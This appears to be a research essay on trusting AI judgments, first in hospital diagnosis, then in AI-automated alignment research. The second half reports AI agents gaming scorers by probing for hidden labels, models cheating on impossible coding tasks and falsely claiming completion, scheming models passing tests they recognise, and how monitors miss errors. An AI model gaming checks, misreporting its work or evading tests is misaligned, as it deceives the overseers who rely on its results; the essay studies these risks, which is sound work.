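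Dividing cases between the AI and doctors works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. With an unfamiliar kind of patient, it may be confident and wrong, and no doctor will check the case. The hospital can reduce this risk by sending a random sample of the confident cases to doctors who don't know what the AI concluded. The MASAI trial was more cautious, using AI to determine how many radiologists would read each mammogram but always having at least one read it.

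### Do doctors lose skill when they rely on AI?

In colonoscopy, a doctor looks through the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But after four Polish centres began using such a system routinely, doctors seem to have become less likely to find adenomas when working without it. In the three months before the system arrived, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%).

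This was not a randomised trial, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the centres may have changed which patients had a colonoscopy without AI. The study also does not show how long any loss of skill would last. This is one study from one country, but the drop was big enough that other hospitals should check for a similar one.

AI assistance can also teach people to diagnose better on their own. In *Tool and Trainer* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people who trained with AI assistance were later 3.2 percentage points more accurate without it than people who had trained unaided, though the true gain could be anywhere from 0.2 to 6.3 points. Whether assistance builds skill may depend on how people use it. A trainee who makes a diagnosis and then compares it with the AI's gets feedback on every case, but a doctor who waits for the AI to mark the screen may stop searching.

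A hospital could have its doctors do a few randomly chosen procedures each month without AI, and check whether their detection rates in those procedures change over time. These patients would get a somewhat less sensitive examination, so the hospital should tell them or have the AI review the recording afterwards.

### Why don't people check?

Unlike the doctor, who can't check her patient's diagnosis in time, many people who take advice from AI could check it and don't. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps researchers review scientific literature and makes them approve each important step. After a short trial, 22 of 63 users said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. Some might be more careful with a real review than they said they would be, but requiring researchers to click "approve" doesn't ensure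 that they read the sources.

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines 153 accounts on Reddit by people who had used AI for their own legal problems. Most did not mention checking the advice, though some may have checked without saying so, and people who post on Reddit are not typical of everyone with a legal problem. A minority compared answers from several models, which protects little when the models make the same mistakes. Others showed the advice to people on legal forums before acting on it, and some of those people pointed out errors.

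Not checking an AI's answer can be reasonable. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, one of whom fully trusted a chatbot when "it's ok to be wrong" and trusted it less when the answer had to be correct. Someone weighing the effort of a check against the harm of a mistake would do the same. It is a mistake to skip an easy check when the decision is serious, for example by not looking up the court case on which one's defence depends.

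*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews what makes people more careful with AI advice. General warnings that AI can make mistakes have had weak and mixed effects. Giving sources works better, because it makes checking easier. Explanations without sources can make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail look promising, and in one study they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

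Training doctors about AI is not enough to protect them from bad advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so we don't know whether the course helped.

Airport security software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag to test whether the screener notices. The same method would suit mandatory checkpoints. A literature-review system, for example, could occasionally insert a false summary, record whether the researcher catches it, and then remove it.

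### What can the doctor do for this patient?

Even if a trial has shown that the AI system helps on average, the doctor still has one patient and a diagnosis that may be wrong. She can start by looking for a treatment that would be tolerable under several diagnoses. Suppose the disease is either autoimmune or viral, and these are the chances of death or serious disability with each treatment (the figures are invented):

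| Treatment | If autoimmune | If viral | Average at 70% autoimmune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the immune system | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| Antiviral drug | 35% | 15% | 29% |
| Both | 12% | 25% | 16% |

Giving both treatments produces the best average result, although neither disease alone calls for both. It remains the best choice as long as the probability of autoimmune disease is between about 30% and 95%. In a hospital where the disease is rare, the evidence behind the system's 70% might justify only 33%, but both figures are within that range, so the doctor can give both treatments without knowing which figure is right.

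This fails if the real disease is not in the table. If the patient has a fungal infection of the brain, the antiviral will do nothing and suppressing the immune system could kill her. The doctor can also ask the AI system which diseases would make the planned treatment dangerous. It may name some the doctor had not thought of, and she can look each one up and rule some of them out quickly.

Next, she can look for a fast test that separates the remaining possibilities. Suppose a test of the fluid around the brain and spine takes a day and is positive in 90% of viral cases and 1% of autoimmune ones. A positive result would lower the probability of autoimmune disease from 70% to about 3%, and she would stop suppressing the immune system. A negative result would raise that probability to 96%, and she could stop the antiviral. The test is worth doing because either result would change the treatment.

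A test can be much less informative for patients unlike those in the studies that evaluated it. For example, it might detect only half of infections with a virus that the patient could have caught abroad. A negative result would then raise the probability to just 82%, so the doctor should continue both treatments. If she assumed the usual detection rate, she would stop the antiviral too early.

She should also write down what she expects to happen and when, so that the team keeps questioning the first diagnosis. For example, if the patient is no better after five days, the team will reconsider the diagnosis from the beginning. But if the patient recovers after two treatments, nobody will know which one worked. The hospital may therefore learn little about the AI system's diagnosis from giving the patient the safest treatment, though the antibody result will still help.

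Some errors are visible only across many patients. According to Sánchez, hundreds of American hospitals used a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw one alert at a time could not have noticed this. A hospital therefore has to collect outcomes for all its patients, including those its AI system did not flag, as MASAI did when it counted interval cancers.

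Follow-up takes longest for rare diseases. A hospital that sees three cases a year would need twenty years to collect the 60 it takes to rule out an error rate of 5%, and it would have replaced the system many times by then. Hospitals can pool their cases, but the pool may still contain few patients from some populations. Sánchez found no eligible study from Latin America. He also describes an algorithm that chose American patients for extra care and used past spending as a measure of illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. More follow-up on spending would have shown that the algorithm's predictions were accurate, because the mistake was using spending to measure illness.

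### Who answers for the decision?

Organisations cannot avoid responsibility by blaming their AI system. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. Courts have also punished lawyers for filings that cited cases AI had invented. In both situations somebody could easily have checked what the AI said, so it is fair to hold them responsible for the error itself.

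It would be less fair to blame the doctor simply because the diagnosis was wrong, since she had no way to check it in time. She can answer for how she made the decision, including whether she told the system about the patient's journey, considered what would happen if the diagnosis was wrong, and arranged follow-up. The hospital should name someone else to answer for buying the system, finding out whether it had been tested on similar patients, and withdrawing it if the results are poor. Sánchez relays a recommendation that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI system's advice, and that they give a reason other than that the advice came from the system. The hospital could then review the disagreements to see whether the doctor or the system was usually right.

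Sánchez explains that a doctor might be liable for following bad advice or for rejecting good advice. If courts punished only rejecting good advice, doctors would learn to follow the system even when they had information it lacked. Naming a responsible person also doesn't teach her about a rare disease, so she needs a specialist she can call.

A lawyer who gives bad advice may owe the client damages. Someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice usually has no professional responsible for it. Owens and colleagues point out that people who rely on a chatbot have to judge the advice themselves and bear the loss if it is wrong.

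## Can AI safety research be relied on if people cannot judge it?

An AI company has trained a new model and must decide whether to release it. Its researchers don't have time to study the model thoroughly, so the company's current model does much of the work. It designs the tests, runs them and sincerely concludes that the new model is safe, but nobody at the company can tell whether that conclusion is right.

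This case is harder than the others because people may discover the mistake too late. A hospital that adopts a poor diagnostic system can track its patients' outcomes and then stop using the system. A drug company tests a new drug on a few dozen people before giving it to thousands. But if a company wrongly concludes that a very capable AI system is safe, the first clear sign of the mistake could be irreversible harm. The company may also use that system to study the next one, and so pass the mistake on.

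AI companies still want AI to do this research. Anthropic says that automating research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) becomes more important as AI begins to build AI, because safety research has to keep pace. It also says that measuring the success of that research is enormously challenging.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, a ratio that shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many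 researchers they could replace (eWeek, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*).

Agents are also getting better at deciding what to do next. Anthropic compared the next steps Claude chose at difficult points in real projects with those a human researcher chose. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

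METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust because the evidence is secret, rather than because it is too difficult to judge.

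### How could a safety assessment be wrong without anyone noticing?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that AI research could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI agent tries to sabotage the work. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, meaning that they are not secretly pursuing goals of their own. The new model that the agents are studying might be. The argument has six steps:

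1. The research should produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming. The company needs this estimate to be well calibrated as well as favourable.
2. Producing it involves hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment errs systematically.
3. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody detects, whether people do it or AI agents trained on people's judgments do.
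4. Errors by AI agents will probably be harder to detect than errors by people.
5. In most fields later work exposes such errors, but here the company could release a dangerous model first.
6. The agents therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and nobody yet knows how to train them to do so.

The second step doesn't apply to all tasks that lack clear criteria. People are good at recognising a picture of a bus, for example, even though it is hard to define exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned instead with tasks such as deciding what a test result implies about a model's behaviour in untested situations, or choosing which lines of research to pursue.

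Researchers can't safely give a model control of a power grid to see whether the model would misuse it. They measure proxies instead, such as whether the model answers honestly under pressure, or whether its internal activity shows signs of deception. Someone has to judge how well those proxies predict what the model would do with real control. Heart researchers faced a similar problem when they used irregular heartbeats to predict deaths, but they could eventually count the deaths.

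Bowkis and colleagues support the third step with an example from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Recent safety assessments provide more direct evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially.

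METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's next report, from August. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both reviews show that outsiders can find some of the flaws in such assessments, though nobody knows how many the reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues' argument doesn't rule out this partial success.

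The fifth step is the most open to dispute. Companies release models of gradually increasing ability, so a failure in a weak model may expose a bad safety method before anyone relies on that method for a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test their methods on models less capable than people, but doubt that the results will hold for much more capable ones. Such tests will be much more useful if dangerous behaviour appears gradually, with small failures first, than if it appears only once a model is capable enough to hide it.

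The sixth step concerns two remedies. Companies could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, but they can't measure whether it does without being able to judge the harder work. They could also use methods such as debate to try to divide a hard judgment into easier ones, but some of the smaller judgments will still be hard, and someone has to combine the answers, which are probabilities that depend on one another.

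### Ten good results and one doubtful assumption

Combining evidence can go wrong even when each piece is sound. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming. AI agents then write ten papers, each testing the model in a different way. A harmless model passes every test, while a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each one. The new model passes all ten.

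If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass them all one time in 1,024. The odds that this model is scheming therefore fall from 1:4 to 1:4,096, a probability of about 0.02%.

Now suppose all ten tests assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. The company is 90% sure of this. If it is wrong, a scheming model will recognise every test and pass it. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is then

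0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 10.1%.

The odds that the model is scheming are now about 1:40, a probability of 2.5%. This is about a hundred times higher than the first figure, though the company has seen the same ten results. If the company would release the model only at a risk below 0.1%, it would do so based on the first calculation but not the second.

More research may hardly help, depending on what it assumes:

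| What the company adds to the ten tests | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Ninety more passes on tests with the same assumption | 2.4% |
| One more pass on a test that doesn't need the assumption | 1.2% |
| Evidence that makes the company 99% sure of the assumption | 0.3% |

AI agents could write the ninety extra papers in a few days, and a reader who counted papers would find them very reassuring. The agents would be far more useful if they looked for a different kind of test or examined the assumption.

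The company can do this only if it knows what the tests have in common. Two papers that use the same technique are obviously connected, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that several papers can depend on one another even if no two of them appear to be related. Connections can also appear suddenly. If the new model is the first that can recognise tests, ten methods that worked on its predecessors may all fail at once.

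Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies have proposed drawing the evidence as a network to show which findings depend on which assumptions. This makes known connections easier to handle, but it can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed. A company could also base its assessment on a few key papers, which would be simpler to combine, but if an AI agent chose them, the company would have to trust that choice.

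### Why might AI's mistakes be harder to spot?

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons:

- Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss.
- AI agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. A reviewer might not think to look for this.
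- Agents with the same training data, and often the same underlying network, are likely to make the same mistakes.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and a larger body of evidence has more hidden connections.
- Research on very capable systems may eventually use arguments that people can't follow at all.

The effect of training on approval is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an AI system's first 1,000 papers contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. The company then trains the system on the reviewers' verdicts, which reduces each kind of error by the share that reviewers catch. These are the errors in the next 1,000 papers:

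| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 50 | 5 |
| Subtle errors | 50 | 45 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 50 | 9 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 50 | 41 |

The training has improved the research by halving the total number of errors. But reviewers used to catch half of all errors and now catch fewer than one in five. A company that judged the system by the errors reviewers caught would think errors had fallen by 82%, when missed errors had fallen by only 18%. The result would be worse if the system learned to make new subtle errors because they made its papers more convincing.

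Some of the evidence that Bowkis and colleagues cite concerns misconduct, not honest mistakes. They report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29% of samples. These results suggest that models exploit weak checks, but they do not show how often a sincere system makes errors that people miss. Bowkis and colleagues also do not measure whether reviewed AI research contains more errors than reviewed human research.

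Research done by AI agents also has an advantage over research done by people, because a company can record every step an agent takes. It can require agents to publish their failed attempts and to write down exactly what they expect before they see the results, which people seldom do.

### Could people train AI to seek the truth?

Critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth doubt that people can train AI to do research they don't know how to do themselves. They argue that confused graders will reward work that shares their confusion. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research*, replies that graders can do their job without knowing the right answer, as long as they recognise good ways of looking for it.

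Clymer proposes training AI agents to improve their beliefs as well as the best human researchers and to report their findings as faithfully as a good human expert. Graders would reward an agent for responding sensibly to evidence and identifying important uncertainties. They would use questions they had no strong opinion about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid questions such as whether guns should be legal. A company could train several agents in slightly different ways and have them debate an important decision before giving a combined answer.

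The company could test the method by withholding everything published after 2020 from the agents' training. If the agents then discovered important results from the following years, that would show they could do research without having seen the answers.

Clymer thinks a company should defer to the agents if they reach better conclusions than people would have reached without them, even if their advice isn't perfect. This is a reasonable standard, and some of Bowkis and colleagues' concerns apply to human researchers too. But it requires comparing the agents' conclusions with people's on questions where nobody knows the answer.

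Clymer makes two main assumptions. The agents must start out broadly sincere, the way most people earnestly try to do their jobs, and they must stay sincere as their work becomes too hard for people to grade. Clymer suggests that agents could monitor one another and correct any that became less sincere. He accepts that training could instead produce agents that only try to make their reasoning look good, and that companies need other research to rule this out.

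One commenter on Clymer's post objected that the worst research is subtly wrong and hard to distinguish from good work. The commenter had found that correcting a language model's mathematics could take longer than doing it from scratch. Clymer answered that training would teach agents to find such mistakes as long as people could identify them. Such training doesn't help with mistakes that people can't identify, which are the ones Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

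The same commenter doubted that a group of agents would keep one another on course. An agent might have no settled aims, or aims that change with its surroundings, rather than being either sincere or secretly hostile. Clymer replied that people are like this too, and that human institutions have still tended to improve over time. The commenter thought that most groups of people assigned to work on alignment would eventually do something else, and that AI agents could change in stranger ways than people.

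The test on withheld research would be valuable, but like any test that uses questions with known answers, it might be a poor guide to questions that nobody can judge.

### When would it be reasonable to let AI take over?

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers handing nearly all of this work to AI systems. They would develop and align their successors, deal with other risks and make strategic decisions, while people kept control of long-term questions about values. Greenblatt would much prefer more time for safety research, but he thinks a handover may be the best available option if companies are in a great hurry.

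His central hope is that the first systems don't need to be perfect. If they are reliable and wise enough, they will make their successors more reliable and wiser, and those will do the same for the next generation. He calls the range of good enough starting points the "Basin of Good Deference".

The reliability of later AI systems can depend heavily on the first one. Suppose the first system gets 20% of its important judgments wrong. If each generation makes a fifth fewer errors than the one before, the tenth successor gets only about 2% wrong, but if each makes a tenth more, it gets 52% wrong. A system in the basin would start a sequence in which errors shrink. Nobody has measured whether errors would shrink or grow starting from current systems.

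Greenblatt suggests aiming for systems that match the best human safety researchers in ability and judgment, rather than waiting for much more capable ones. People can oversee less capable systems more easily, and he thinks such systems are less likely to scheme. Systems at the expert level might also work more than thirty times as fast as people, so the company wouldn't need more capable ones just to save time.

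Greenblatt guesses that the systems, given a good start and a month or so of lead time, would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, though he puts a question mark after the figure. He assumes that people have already solved several hard problems, so that the systems are not scheming, nobody has tampered with their training, and they do not behave differently because they know they are in a test. If a company thought there was a 50% chance that all this was true, and no chance of managing the risks otherwise, Greenblatt's 90% would become 45%.

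Greenblatt also says that it is unclear how the basin works, how hard it is to reach, or whether it exists, though he is fairly confident that something like it does. Making systems wiser might take so much more effort than making them more capable that they fall behind. Human experts also disagree strongly about AI risk, so matching them may not be enough. Greenblatt answers that AI systems would have enough time to pursue several approaches at once and settle many disagreements with experiments. This would work for disagreements about measurable facts, but less well for those about what the measurements mean, where Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to survive.

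### What have automated alignment researchers achieved?

AI agents have already done well at alignment research when their results were easy to score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem meant to resemble people supervising a more capable AI system. A small language model, the teacher, labelled examples but made many mistakes. The agents had to use those labels to train a larger model to outperform the teacher.

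The measure was the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score when trained on correct labels − teacher's score).

If the teacher scored 60% and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a student that scored 70% would have recovered half of the gap. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in another five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, far longer than the two people could have, but cost only about $18,000.

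Wen and colleagues could check these results because they had the correct labels, which they hid from the agents. Even so, the agents found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some worked out a correct label by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. In a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to assess and ignored the teacher.

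The agents' methods did not always work in new settings. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on new kinds of data. One worked for both mathematics and coding, and the other only for mathematics. When they tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they did not adapt the method well enough.

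Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and overconfidence. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models and improved them according to their benchmark scores. The researchers then tested the methods in three further ways:

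- On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the agents' leading method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours.
- In simulated conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool released in 2025, the chosen method reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison.
- The improvement on the unseen benchmark remained when the researchers used the chosen methods on models up to 4.7 times larger.

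Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven. But the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after a test, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many scores also favours methods that scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

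In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is close to what a company would want from an automated safety researcher, except that Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on the same audit used to evaluate the result.

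A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by AI agents, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping for a luckier score. The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and reviewed the suspicious cases.

The agents also tended to settle on similar ideas. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. This similarity would be a serious problem if a company counted those methods as separate evidence that its new model was safe, but it matters little when a benchmark can show whether the method works.

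In both experiments, people still had to make the hardest judgments. Scores could not show whether a small model teaching a larger one resembles people supervising a system far more capable than they are, or whether the ten behaviours include the one that will matter most in the next model. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

### Can people find out what a model knows?

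A company might ask the new model whether it is safe instead of judging the research, but the company would then need to know that the model was saying what it believed. Researchers call the problem of training a capable system to report its beliefs honestly *eliciting latent knowledge*. The problem is hardest when nobody can label the answers right or wrong.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that navigates with a camera and a laser scanner. Its operator receives the same data but can't interpret the laser measurements, so the drone may detect an object's shape when the operator can't. The operator then can't reward the drone for describing the object correctly, because that would require knowing the shape.

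Training the drone on objects that people can identify doesn't ensure that it will be honest about the rest. Friedl and colleagues proved that even flawless labels can't guarantee honesty. As long as the operator is right in every training case, a system that predicts the operator's conclusions earns the same rewards as one that reports its own beliefs. The two differ only in cases where the operator would be wrong, which arise only after training.

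The theorem doesn't establish how often training produces the wrong system. It also applies only to training based on behaviour alone, so researchers can still look inside the model. One of the agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment searched the larger model's internal activity for a pattern that might distinguish true answers from false ones, without using any correct labels. It could find such a pattern but not tell which end of it meant "true", so it chose the end that agreed more often with the teacher's labels. The full method, which had several other steps, recovered 93% of the performance gap.

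Wen and colleagues knew that this had worked because they had the correct labels. Without those labels, a researcher couldn't be sure that the pattern represented truth rather than, say, what most people believe. Even if researchers could reliably read a model's beliefs, the model might be sincerely wrong about its own future behaviour.

### Which uses need less trust?

AI can speed up safety research without making the final judgment. One commenter on Clymer's post thought that agents able to do week-long programming tasks, but without interesting ideas of their own, could make this research five to ten times faster. Another doubted that enough of the research consisted of such tasks. If agents did their share instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, agents would have to do 80% of the work to make the research five times faster, and 90% to make it ten times faster.

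Looking for flaws is a good use of AI because people can often check a flaw once an agent has pointed it out. A person might never notice that a file name reveals the purpose of a test, but can confirm it in seconds when told. An agent could also list the assumptions that ten favourable papers share. If an agent finds no flaws, that is much weaker evidence, because it may have missed the same flaws as the agents that wrote the papers.

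A company can estimate how many errors a review misses by planting some, as Bowkis and colleagues propose. Suppose one team hides 40 errors in a collection of papers, and reviewers working with AI find 30 of them, along with 15 genuine errors. The reviewers found three quarters of the planted errors, so if genuine errors are as easy to find, there were about 20 of them and about 5 remain, but more remain if genuine errors are harder to find.

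Agents can also propose experiments. Running a bad one wastes some time and computing power, but people can examine the evidence from a good one no matter who proposed it. People still have to decide whether the experiment measures anything important. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI to predict which experiments will succeed, so researchers can save the longest and most expensive experiments for the best ideas. The company could compare those predictions with the results.

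Agents can also build tools and repeat earlier work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data from a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve fifteen months later. Reproducing a result doesn't show that the paper's interpretation of it is correct, but when agents do this work, people have more time to spend on interpretation.

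A company could also let unchecked AI research raise its estimate of the danger but not lower it. If an agent reported a new way for the model to evade its tests, the company would delay the release and investigate. If an agent reported that there was no such way, the company would wait for evidence that people could check. This rule would cause many needless delays and investigations if agents raised hundreds of false alarms, and some alarms would be as hard to check as the reassurances.
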